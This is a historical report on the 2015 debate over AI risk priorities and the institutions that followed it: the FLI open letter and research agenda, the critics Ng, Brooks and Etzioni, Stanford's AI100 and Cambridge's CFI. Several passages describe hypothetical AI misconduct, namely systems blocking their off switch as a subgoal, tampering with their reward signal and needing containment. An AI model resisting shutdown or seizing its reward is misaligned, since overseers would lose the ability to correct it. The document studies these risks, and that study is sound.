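# Research centres founded in the wake of the 2015 debate over AI risk priorities

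## The 2015 debate over which AI risks to study first

Between the end of 2014 and 2017, universities, foundations and technology companies set up several institutions to study what artificial intelligence (AI) would do to people. The best known are the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University (AI100), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge (CFI), the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley (CHAI) and the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit founded by technology companies. At the time, AI researchers were arguing about which risks to prioritise. Some wanted to prepare for machines that people could no longer control. Others thought this was premature, or a distraction from harm that AI was already doing or was about to do.

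Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems will pursue goals people did not intend, and that people will no longer be able to correct or stop them. Suppose a very capable machine chooses the actions most likely to complete its task. Even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, plans that keep it running will tend to score best, because it can't complete the task if someone switches it off. Some of those plans may involve blocking the off switch.

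Near-term concerns are harms from AI systems in use or close to use, such as bias, unsafe vehicles, lost jobs, lost privacy and autonomous weapons. One example is a self-driving car that returns control to a driver who has stopped watching the road. Long-term concerns are the effects people expect from much more capable future AI. Loss of control is the main one, but a world in which machines can do almost every job would also raise problems, even if people kept control of them. Later researchers criticised the division between near and long term, but people on both sides of the 2015 debate argued in these terms.

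### From a philosopher's book to an open letter

The worry is about as old as computing. Dafoe and Russell (2016) recalled in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it. It reached a wide public in 2014 through *Superintelligence*, a book by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The title refers to AI that far exceeds people in general intelligence. According to Dafoe and Russell, the danger comes from deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because its behaviour is hard to predict and deploying it may be irreversible. Bostrom stated explicitly that the argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

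Famous readers and commentators used stronger language. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned of a big danger in the not-too-distant future. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni opened a rebuttal with both remarks. The Dragon's Tales reposted that opening in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* in December 2014.

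The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit founded in 2014, then brought the parties together. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it hosted a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. No journalists attended, and participants agreed not to repeat one another's remarks without permission. The programme, which FLI published in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), gave the two kinds of concern about equal time. One long session covered jobs and the economy, and another covered law and ethics for autonomous systems. A third was about how and when human-level AI might arrive. The fourth, whose speakers included Bostrom and Musk, covered the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI system could design a better one, which would design a better one still, and so on.

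Several people who organised or attended the meeting went on to lead the new institutions. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, founded CHAI, and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price became CFI's first director. Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft helped start PAI.

FLI released an open letter on 11 January. It then had just over 70 signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which had supported the conference. FLI's own page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now lists 11,251. In the short, mild letter, the signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction,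 or use the word "safety", so a researcher could sign it while rejecting the ideas in *Superintelligence*. Etzioni and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it, as did Bostrom, Hawking and Musk. The long list of names is therefore good evidence that researchers wanted this kind of work done, but not of what they thought about loss of control.

Musk still took it as a strong signal. On 15 January he announced a $10 million gift to FLI for research grants. His reason, quoted in Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, was that leading AI researchers were now "saying that AI safety is important".

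### The research agenda attached to the letter

The substance was in a longer document that the letter linked to. Russell drafted it with Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was FLI's president. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) divided the work into short-term and long-term research.

The short-term half begins with questions of economics and law: which jobs automation will take first, what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, what will happen to privacy once software can interpret phone lines and camera footage, and who is liable when a self-driving car kills somebody. The three remarked that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits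 instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. This half doesn't mention biased decisions by algorithms, which became a leading near-term concern within a few years, and it mentions race, class and gender only in connection with unequal incomes.

After economics and law comes computer science, under four headings, and the same four headings organise the whole of the long-term half.

| Heading | Question | In a present system | In a far more capable one |
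|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal specification? | Proofs about the software of a self-driving car | Proofs about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Does a system that meets its specification behave as people want? | A vacuum robot that games its instructions | A learning system that seizes its own reward signal |
| Security | Can anyone manipulate it? | Cyberattacks on AI in critical roles | A "container" for a system that may itself be the attacker |
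| Control | Can people correct it once it is running? | Passing the wheel between car and driver | Keeping the off switch usable |

Control is the clearest example of a research question that applies to both cars and superintelligence. In a self-driving car, engineers have to work out when and how to transfer control safely between automated navigation and a driver who may not be paying attention. People would want the same override for a very general system, but the system's own planning may work against them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark pointed out that avoiding shutdown is a natural subgoal of almost any task, as is acquiring resources such as information and freedom of action. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, whose goals or decision procedures give them no reason to resist shutdown or alteration.

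The problem of validity is that a system can be proved correct and still do harm. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can do harm either because φ is false of the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The agenda's example comes from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof would reveal the mistake, since nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ.

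Future systems could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Nobody can write down everything people care about, and even translating a body of law literally into a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) was far out of reach. A system that learns from rewards may also find that it gets more reward by tampering with the reward signal than by doing its job. Making an AI system's goals match what people want is called the value alignment problem. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark recommended inverse reinforcement learning as one approach, in which a system infers a person's preferences from their behaviour.

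The short-term and long-term problems have less in common under the other two headings, verification and security. Verification had already succeeded for some existing systems, such as seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had checked mathematically against its specification. In the long term, a system that improves itself would have to establish that its successors are reliable, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently strong formal system from proving this in the obvious way about a system as strong as itself. Verifying a self-driving car does not raise this problem. In security, protecting against malware is only loosely related to building a container for a machine more capable than its guards. The shared headings gave researchers a common vocabulary, but solving the short-term problem would not always bring progress on the long-term one.

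Few people expected human-level AI soon, but Russell, Dewey and Tegmark justified the long-term half of the work by comparing it to home insurance. A modest premium makes sense as long as the chance of fire is not negligible, and few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible. Confident experts had been wrong before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine". The comparison justifies spending something on this research, but it doesn't show how much. It also assumes that useful research can begin before anyone knows what the machines will look like, and the critics' best objection was to that assumption.

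### The objections and the replies

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most famous version of the objection. In February 2015 he told an interviewer that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution on a colonised Mars in hundreds of years, he said, but working on the problem today would be unproductive. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* has the full exchange. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no path to it from current software and no way to work on it now. His own worry was jobs, and at a conference a few weeks earlier he had named widespread unemployment as the worst case, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015).

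Before the letter appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had set out a longer technical argument in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay carried by the site Robohub. He argued that people were confusing real advances in machine learning with the far harder job of building a mind with intentions. A network that can label pictures of cats has no grasp of what a cat is. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by his former company iRobot, was perhaps the most autonomous robot in ordinary use, and it did not distinguish a person from a table leg. Malevolent AI would need an intention to do harm, a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of people and the means to outmanoeuvre them physically. Faster computers alone would not supply these. Brooks expected the work to take centuries, and thought that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality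 of a lizard within thirty years.

Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, thought the popular fear of AI confused intelligence with autonomy. He compared the idea of AI acting for its own purposes to a calculator starting its own calculations. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reprinted passages in which he added that programs of the day could not pass a science test for ten-year-olds, and that fear might lead people to hold back technology that would save lives. He still held this view in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. He called AlphaGo "nothing more than a fancy calculator" in remarks reported by GeekWire.

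Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni that year. The risk they described requires only a capable optimiser with a badly specified objective, not malice or consciousness. This answers much of what Brooks and Etzioni had said about evil intentions, but not Brooks's point that machines of the time understood very little of the world. To show that breakthroughs can come sooner than experts expect, Dafoe and Russell noted that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic power. They also rejected the argument that a distant catastrophe can wait, since the same reasoning would excuse inaction on climate change. They argued that studying AI's risks does not mean overlooking its benefits, just as a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns is not overlooking cheap electricity.

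The exchange also involved two surveys. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent answered that it would take more than 25 years. He took this as evidence that they saw no threat, but Russell had given the same answer and considered the threat serious. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited researchers in the field about outcomes, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. The two surveys are compatible, and the camps disagreed less about when superintelligence would arrive than about what a distant date would imply about the risk.

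The sceptics' forecasts have held up poorly. AI systems have long since passed school science tests, and the most capable ones grew out of deep learning, the technique Ng was applying at Baidu when he could see no path from it to danger. His point about productivity is harder to judge, because it depends on whether early work is relevant to later machines. The agenda's own reference list contains one piece of evidence against him, since its sources for inverse reinforcement learning include a 2000 paper by Ng and Stuart Russell.

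### The middle position

Tom Dietterich and Horvitz both signed the letter, though neither was as concerned as Bostrom. Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Horvitz was a former AAAI president who had co-chaired its 2009 panel on the long-term future of AI. The two published a first statement, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2015 and a fuller one in October.

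In the October article, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, doubted the intelligence explosion. It ran against what computer scientists knew about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning, although they allowed that self-design might still produce large jumps in ability. Researchers should go on studying loss of control "via any pathway", they wrote, even if they judged the risk very small and far off. More important, in their view, were five nearer risks:

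- Programming errors, which are harder to exclude when a system has learned its behaviour from data.
- Cyberattacks, including new ones in which an adversary corrupts the training data.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine carries out an order literally. A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it does 125 miles an hour.
- Shared autonomy, where control passes quickly between person and machine. Aircraft have crashed because pilots who took over from the autopilot misunderstood the situation.
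- The effect of automation on jobs and on the distribution of wealth.

Their argument relies heavily on the airport example. They said that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on it, in which people fail to instruct a system properly and it does what they said instead of what they meant. If so, an engineer who teaches a car to interpret a hurried passenger sensibly is also working on the long-term problem, and there is less to disagree about. But their proposed remedy, a machine that stops to ask for directions and stays open to feedback, assumes that people can still correct the machine. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought people might lose that ability with very capable systems.

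Dietterich also treated loss of control as a separate problem from intelligence. In a comment that Etopia News (2015) printed in July, he observed that any programmer knows an ordinary bug can make a computer uncontrollable. Someone can usually interrupt the program or restart the machine, but as engineers harden computers against attack, they may also make them harder to stop when something goes wrong. Dietterich and Horvitz made the related point in October that an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for synthesising molecules would not need to be particularly intelligent to be dangerous.

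### The first grants

Meanwhile, on 1 July 2015, FLI announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. (Its later tally, in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, is $6.5 million.) Musk's gift supplied $6 million of this round's budget. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then attached to the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 after its staff and their adviser Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, read the first applications and found more good ones than Musk's share would cover. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the staff valued the individual projects but also wanted the competition to succeed because it was the first to offer mainstream academics money for this subject. This was field-building, which means funding posts, centres and students so that a subject becomes an established area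 of research.

The awards covered both halves of the agenda. Heather Roff received $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, to study how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons. Michael Webb at Stanford studied the economic effects of AI, and Peter Asaro studied legal liability for the actions of autonomous machines. Dietterich worked on systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long devoted to superintelligence, worked on mathematical toy models of machines that do not resist correction. Russell received a grant to study how machines might learn what people value. The largest award in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* was $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the round, which went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford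 and Cambridge centre on AI strategy and policy.

One grant paid for research on how to set priorities. Owen Cotton-Barratt set out to model how a funder should divide money among safety projects when nobody knows how soon human-level AI will come. If it comes soon, direct work on safety has to happen now or not at all. If it comes late, more people will be available to work on safety later, and theory and training are the better investment today. People are also better at solving problems close at hand, which favours near-term work regardless of its importance. Cotton-Barratt's model was to give weight to both early and late arrival, while Ng's comparison with Mars covers only late arrival.

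Open Philanthropy openly acknowledged the weak points. Its staff thought the research might turn out to be useless, a risk they considered inherent in such a young field. Advice to keep budgets under $100,000 may have put off some strong applicants, which may be why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The people involved were also closely connected. Dewey had helped draft the agenda and run the competition, and he was a friend and former colleague of one of the analysts who decided on Open Philanthropy's contribution. Open Philanthropy had hired him by the time of its follow-up report (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

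Neither the letter nor Musk's money played a part in the founding of AI100, which Stanford announced in December 2014, weeks before the Puerto Rico meeting. AI100 instead influenced the debate. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed it among recently announced programmes, and the long-term half of their paper quoted in its support the memorandum in which Horvitz had framed the study, with "Loss of Control of AI systems" as one of its topics. This report groups these institutions by period, and the 2015 debate did not cause all of them to be founded.

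## Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, 2014–2016

AI100 grew out of an earlier study Eric Horvitz organised in 2008 and 2009, while he was president of AAAI. Inventors and novelists were then drawing large audiences with talk of a "singularity", the moment when machines become smarter than people and change the world faster than anyone can follow. Horvitz told a reporter that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture. He thought computer scientists would eventually have to give their own assessment, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009).

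### The Asilomar panel

Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, assembled a panel of 25, most of them AI researchers. AAAI's list of members includes Ng, Etzioni and Dietterich, three of the people who disagreed about AI risk six years later, in 2015. The terms of reference included a review of concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to work out rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes between organisms. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained that they had chosen the site partly for this association but thought the two situations very different. The biologists had stopped some of their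 experiments and needed an answer quickly, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace many of its researchers found disappointing.

The panel worked in three groups. The near-term group recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning to the people working with them, and on malicious software that might one day study its victims before acting. The group on law and ethics discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does unforeseen damage, and what happens when machines appear to care about people. The long-term group, chaired by David McAllester, considered the intelligence explosion and loss of control.

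Horvitz and Selman summed up the panel's view of both of these as "overall skepticism". The long-term group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to nearer problems that people could act on. Its members still saw value in research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave. Some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" to make it easier to judge how likely one was. Horvitz and Selman wrote that researchers should share their reasons for feeling comfortable, but did not give those reasons.

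The panel was also less united than this summary suggests. In *The Singularity*, a blog post about the study, Lance (2009) described a conversation with McAllester, who chaired the long-term group. McAllester thought that computers would definitely outthink people one day, possibly within a couple of decades. He also expected an intelligence explosion, which he called a "chain reaction", although the panel as a whole doubted this. Horvitz's account later changed. His December 2016 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), listed "differences" over superintelligence among the panel's findings, along with a need to study how people specify and control what a system does, but did not mention scepticism.

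### The endowment and the committees

Horvitz decided that one meeting could not settle questions like these and that somebody should keep returning to them. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford, where he had studied, and the university accepted in June. He and his wife, Mary, paid for the endowment, GeekWire reported, and intended it to last as long as Stanford does.

A standing committee with rotating membership runs the study. Every five years the committee sets a subject and recruits a separate panel, which spends about a year assessing AI and its effects and then publishes a report. The second report came out in 2021, and AI100 has announced a third for 2026. The committee can also commission special studies between reports. Stanford keeps an archive so later panels can compare earlier predictions with what happened.

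The first committee had seven members, with the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz as chair. Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer, was faculty director. Many of the same people were involved throughout, so the committee that asked the questions and the panel that answered them were not fully independent checks on each other. Four of the seven committee members had been on the Asilomar panel, and so had five of the seventeen people who wrote the first report. Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, was a donor, a committee member and the author of the memo that framed the study. In slides for a 2015 conference, AI100 labelled the memo the donors' memo, but it did not bind the committee. Horvitz said that its topics might change over time, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015).

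### The framing memo

In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) proposed 18 topics, ranging from privacy, war and crime to neuroscience and whether machines could be conscious. He asked whether software that sounds human on the telephone should have to identify itself as a machine, and what would happen to democracy once systems could learn to change people's votes without their noticing.

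Loss of control has its own entry, one of the longest. Horvitz noted that some people feared superintelligences that would not act as humans wished, and that such machines might arrive slowly or suddenly. He posed as open questions whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help. By including these questions, he gave loss of control a place in a permanent research programme, five years after the Asilomar panel had recommended reassuring the public about it. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Research could address them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or by finding ways to make them less likely.

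That sentence allowed a researcher who thought the danger imaginary to support studying it. It also made public anxiety a problem in its own right, which Horvitz returned to under two other headings. Under psychology, he asked what fears of superintelligence were based on. Under communication, he asked whether anxiety about losing control, which some people considered "premature or erroneous", might slow or stop research that would benefit humanity. In an entry on safety and autonomy, he proposed using mathematical proof and decision theory to keep systems within safe behaviour. He also proposed building systems that recognise when they know too little to act and ask a person for help. He expected such advances to be relevant to loss of control as well.

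The memo's main judgement, though, is that delays and missed opportunities in using AI "will likely continue to outweigh concerns that some have voiced" about its applications and influences. Horvitz observed that AI methods of proven value had not reached hospitals, schools and roads, and that this was costing money and leading to deaths. Others were arguing over whether to study near-term or long-term concerns first, but Horvitz thought that failing to use AI was probably a bigger problem than either.

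The argument is strong for medicine. If a program reliably catches an infection that doctors miss, some patients will die in every hospital that does not use it. The argument is weaker as a general ranking, because Horvitz gave no estimate for either side. A hospital that adopts a good program five years late loses five years of its benefits, but people who lose control of a very capable system may never regain it, so even a small chance of that could outweigh a large and certain loss. Horvitz did not expect people to lose control of such systems, and said so publicly in January 2015. His position in the memo is close to the one he took with Dietterich later that year.

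### The first report

The committee had expected to spend several years on preparation, but it shortened the schedule because AI attracted so much public interest within a few months of the launch (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*). Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the study panel. Most of its seventeen members were AI researchers from universities and companies, and the rest came from law, economics and policy. The panel included Brooks and Etzioni, two of the best-known sceptics about loss of control, but none of the three people who had drafted the 2015 research agenda. It began work in autumn 2015, drafted several sections in a single day the following February, and published its report on 1 September 2016.

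The committee considered surveying AI's subfields or closely studying one technology or industry, but chose to focus the first report on everyday life in a typical North American city in 2030. It chose a city because many uses of AI would interact there, and limited the report to North America because the panel did not have time to cover cities worldwide adequately. This focus excluded military uses, although warfare was one of Horvitz's 18 topics. The committee said it did not mean to play down the importance of military uses.

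AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers roughly the previous fifteen years and the next fifteen in each of eight domains.

| Domain | What the panel expected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Self-driving cars become common, and people own fewer cars and live further from work | Safe, reliable hardware |
| Home and service robots | Robots deliver packages and clean offices | The cost of mechanical parts, which limits robots to narrow jobs |
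| Healthcare | Better outcomes for millions of patients | Winning the trust of doctors and patients, and sharing data |
| Education | Tutoring adapted to each pupil | Combining it with teaching in person |
| Low-resource communities | Predicting which children are at risk of lead poisoning, and distributing food better | Trust, and a lack of funding for work with no commercial use |
| Public safety and security | Heavy use of cameras, drones and software that predicts crime | Bias, and surveillance of innocent people |
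| Employment | AI takes over tasks more often than whole jobs | Sharing the gains |
| Entertainment | More interactive and personal media | Less contact between people |

The panel gave much more attention to bias than Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had in their agenda. Its members noted that some speech recognition worked poorly for women and for people with accents. They also explained that an algorithm may discriminate even when a person's race is withheld from it, because other data, such as a zip code, may be closely correlated with race. But they thought that carefully designed systems could be less biased than human officials. They did not expect a sudden collapse in employment, but warned that most citizens might eventually be unable to earn an acceptable living from their work. They mentioned a guaranteed basic income as one response.

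The panel wrote about specialised systems because it could find no other kind. Every application took years of research and had to be built separately for its task. Grosz and Stone gave the example of driving a car and folding laundry, which needed quite different algorithms. A computer's success at one was little evidence that it could learn the other, though people tend to assume it could because a person who can do one can usually do both. They wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", and that the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

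Loss of control therefore received a few sentences in the summary and overview. The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that no machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" had been developed, and that none were likely in the near future. It also wrote that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible."

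These sentences differ in strength. Most people worried about loss of control would have accepted the first in 2016, because it is limited by the word "imminent" and Bostrom and Russell did not think the danger was close either. The second depends on the assumption that a dangerous machine would need lasting goals and intentions of its own, which Dafoe and Russell rejected in their reply to Etzioni the same year. The third is the strongest claim. "Probably even possible" has no time limit, so a study of North American cities up to 2030 could not support it. Neither Bostrom nor Russell had predicted a "race of superhuman robots", which is an image from films.

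Like Horvitz, the panel worried that fear of AI could do harm. Its members wrote that if society approached AI mainly with suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow the technology or drive it underground, which would also hinder work on safety. They thought misunderstanding, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could turn people against technologies that would benefit everyone. They opposed regulating AI in general because it had no clear definition and its risks varied so much between domains. Instead they asked for more technical expertise in government and more money for research on AI's social effects. They also wanted to remove obstacles for outside researchers, who could not be sure that American computer-crime and copyright law allowed them to take apart and test commercial systems.

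### Arguments about the scope

There were good reasons to write about cities and specialised systems. The panel had fifteen years of evidence on self-driving cars and medical software, and nothing comparable on superintelligence. Officials also needed advice at once. States were already using algorithms in parole decisions to predict whether prisoners would reoffend, and the first traffic death involving an autonomous car, a Tesla, occurred in 2016. Finally, AI100 was designed to produce a new report every five years, so if general-purpose AI came closer, a later panel could take it up with better information. This last argument is the strongest, though it depends on AI not changing too much between reports.

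The main argument against the scope comes from the framing memo, in which Horvitz had asked whether people could lose control of AI, by what paths, and what research would reduce the chance. The panel reached a conclusion about the near future without examining any of those paths, and none of its three recommendations was about keeping control of more capable systems. Its report reassured the public, as the Asilomar group had suggested in 2009, but Horvitz had asked for a study. Many other bodies could have produced a fifteen-year forecast, while a project funded for a century was unusually well placed to look further ahead.

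Selman, the other chair at Asilomar, had meanwhile come to see the subject as more pressing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, he recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency, but that "a good fraction of AI researchers" had changed their minds within five years. He attributed this mainly to machines having begun to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed a description of the world would be supplied to them. Now a system could produce that description itself, so researchers could connect the older methods to it and to one another. Selman expected this integration to be a "game changer". He proposed safeguards for the systems that might result, including provable limits on their behaviour and separate AI modules to monitor them.

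If Selman was right, the panel had drawn the wrong lesson from the products of 2016. Engineers had built each system separately, but that did not show they would always have to. The panel itself noted that AlphaGo combined several learning algorithms with a search procedure. Well within the period the panel was trying to foresee, developers overcame the barrier between tasks mostly by another method, training large language models on text of every kind. A single model can now write software, tutor a pupil and summarise a contract without years of rebuilding for each job.

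The press received the report favourably in 2016. GeekWire told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least fifteen years, and contrasted the panel's findings with the warnings of Hawking and Musk. Some readers objected that the panel drew on too few countries and disciplines. Two years later, Grosz and Stone agreed, and blamed the shortened schedule.

They also credited the report with helping to shape the White House workshops on AI and the publications that followed. Officials were already reviewing the results of the 2016 workshops when the report came out, so it is more likely to have influenced the publications than the workshops themselves. The prime minister of Finland invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy in February 2017. The standing committee added members from the social sciences and humanities, and said it expected future panels to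 consider military uses.

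## The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2015–2021

On 3 December 2015 the University of Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, had granted it £10 million (about $15 million) to set up CFI. FLI had divided less than half as much among 37 teams that summer. The grant allowed Cambridge to employ researchers for a decade, whereas AI100 relied on panels that worked for about a year, wrote a report and disbanded.

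Huw Price became CFI's director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who works on machine learning, became his deputy. Three other universities joined as partners. Bostrom led the group at Oxford, Russell the one at Berkeley, and Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London. Bostrom and Russell both took loss of control very seriously. The Trust chose CFI as one of four centres in a competition for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. The competition was not specifically for AI proposals.

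### Why Cambridge wanted a second centre

Cambridge already had CSER, which Price had founded in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CSER studies threats to humanity's future, including AI, climate change, disease and war. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, developed the proposal for CFI there with the university's humanities research centre. The new centre would work closely with CSER but stand alone, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

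In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, published on FLI's website, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained that CFI would have a broader remit than CSER, whose AI work concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence. CSER had less reason to study biased algorithms or AI's potential benefits than machines that might end civilisation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also wanted researchers to be able to make careers in the field. He expected the grant to pay for about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities, and thought ten years of funding would help persuade talented people that they could stay. The grant would support field-building over a longer period than FLI's grants did. A broad centre could also recruit scholars who had little patience with talk of superintelligence. One of them, the AI pioneer Margaret Boden, joined CFI's advisory board and wrote in a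 2016 book that people had hyped AI's future since the field began.

### How the founders described it

The founders described CFI differently to different audiences. In its press release, the University of Cambridge (2015) promised research on AI's opportunities and challenges, "both short and long term", but most of the release was about the long term. It began with the prospect of human-level AI within the century and machines far more intelligent than people, then gave Russell's and Hawking's views on how momentous that would be. The only clear near-term example was autonomous weapons and drones, in a quotation from Ó hÉigeartaigh.

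FLI published the same release with a more direct introduction by Ó hÉigeartaigh. He wrote that CFI would build on the Puerto Rico meeting and have "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core". He presented near-term problems such as autonomous weapons as an addition to that core. Oxford also emphasised the long term. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom welcomed the Trust's support for a "fledgling field", and the school's director spoke of long-term impacts.

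The local paper, Cambridge News, said in a headline that the centre would "move away from science fiction". The article's opening lines survive in Lifeboat Foundation's *Cambridge University launches £10 million AI research centre*. They begin with the question of what will happen when machines become smarter than people, and explain that this was once a question for science fiction writers but had become a pressing one for scientists and philosophers. This is nearly the opposite of what the headline suggests on its own, which is that CFI did not intend to study superintelligence.

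By the time CFI opened on 19 October 2016, the emphasis had changed. The University of Cambridge (2016) announced projects on autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and democracy, and called CFI the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term". Horvitz's memo for AI100 had covered the same range two years earlier, so what was new about CFI was its permanent staff.

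Hawking said at the opening that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the last. He listed four dangers: powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, disruption to the economy and, at some future time, an AI with "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. The university's news story, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, quoted the first two in its main text and left the other two, including the loss-of-control risk, to the transcript. Boden, who also spoke, was more concerned about AI's limitations, and warned of grave dangers if people overlooked them and used AI uncritically.

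### The first projects

The university counted seven projects in the first three-year phase. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* reproduced six titles from CFI's website, and others appear in the university's announcements and in Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects*. CFI did not sort them by time horizon, but its descriptions suggest this division:

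| Early project | Subject | Main horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The value alignment problem | Preventing increasingly autonomous systems from acting against human values by accident | Long term |
| Kinds of intelligence | Comparing human, animal and machine minds, partly to predict general-purpose AI | Long term |
| Agents and persons | Whether an AI could be a person, and what that would do to people's idea of themselves | Long term |
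| Horizon-scanning and road-mapping | Possible breakthroughs and their social consequences | Both |
| Policy and responsible innovation | Cooperation between technologists and governments | Both |
| Politics and democracy | Accountability, representation and what kind of politics could control AI | Both |
| Science, value and the future of intelligence | Values hidden in the science of intelligence | Both |
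| Autonomous weapons | Prospects for regulation | Near term |
| Trust and transparency | Making the decisions of algorithms understandable | Near term |

Some of CFI's projects are hard to classify as near-term or long-term. Its researchers wanted to regulate autonomous weapons partly because military demand was a strong incentive to build high-level AI, which is a long-term reason for near-term work. Research on value alignment can also improve systems already in use. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an account for other philosophers of science, Price counted ten projects and called them the "root structure" of a new community. He wanted them to draw in researchers from many fields as well as produce results, which helps explain their variety.

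### Testing machines as psychologists test animals

The project on kinds of intelligence started from the difficulty of defining intelligence. According to the Centre's *Kinds of intelligence*, the researchers hoped to map the possible kinds, whether biological, artificial or a mixture, to better predict when general-purpose AI would arrive and what risks it would bring. Their best-known product was Animal-AI, a set of tests borrowed from experiments on animals.

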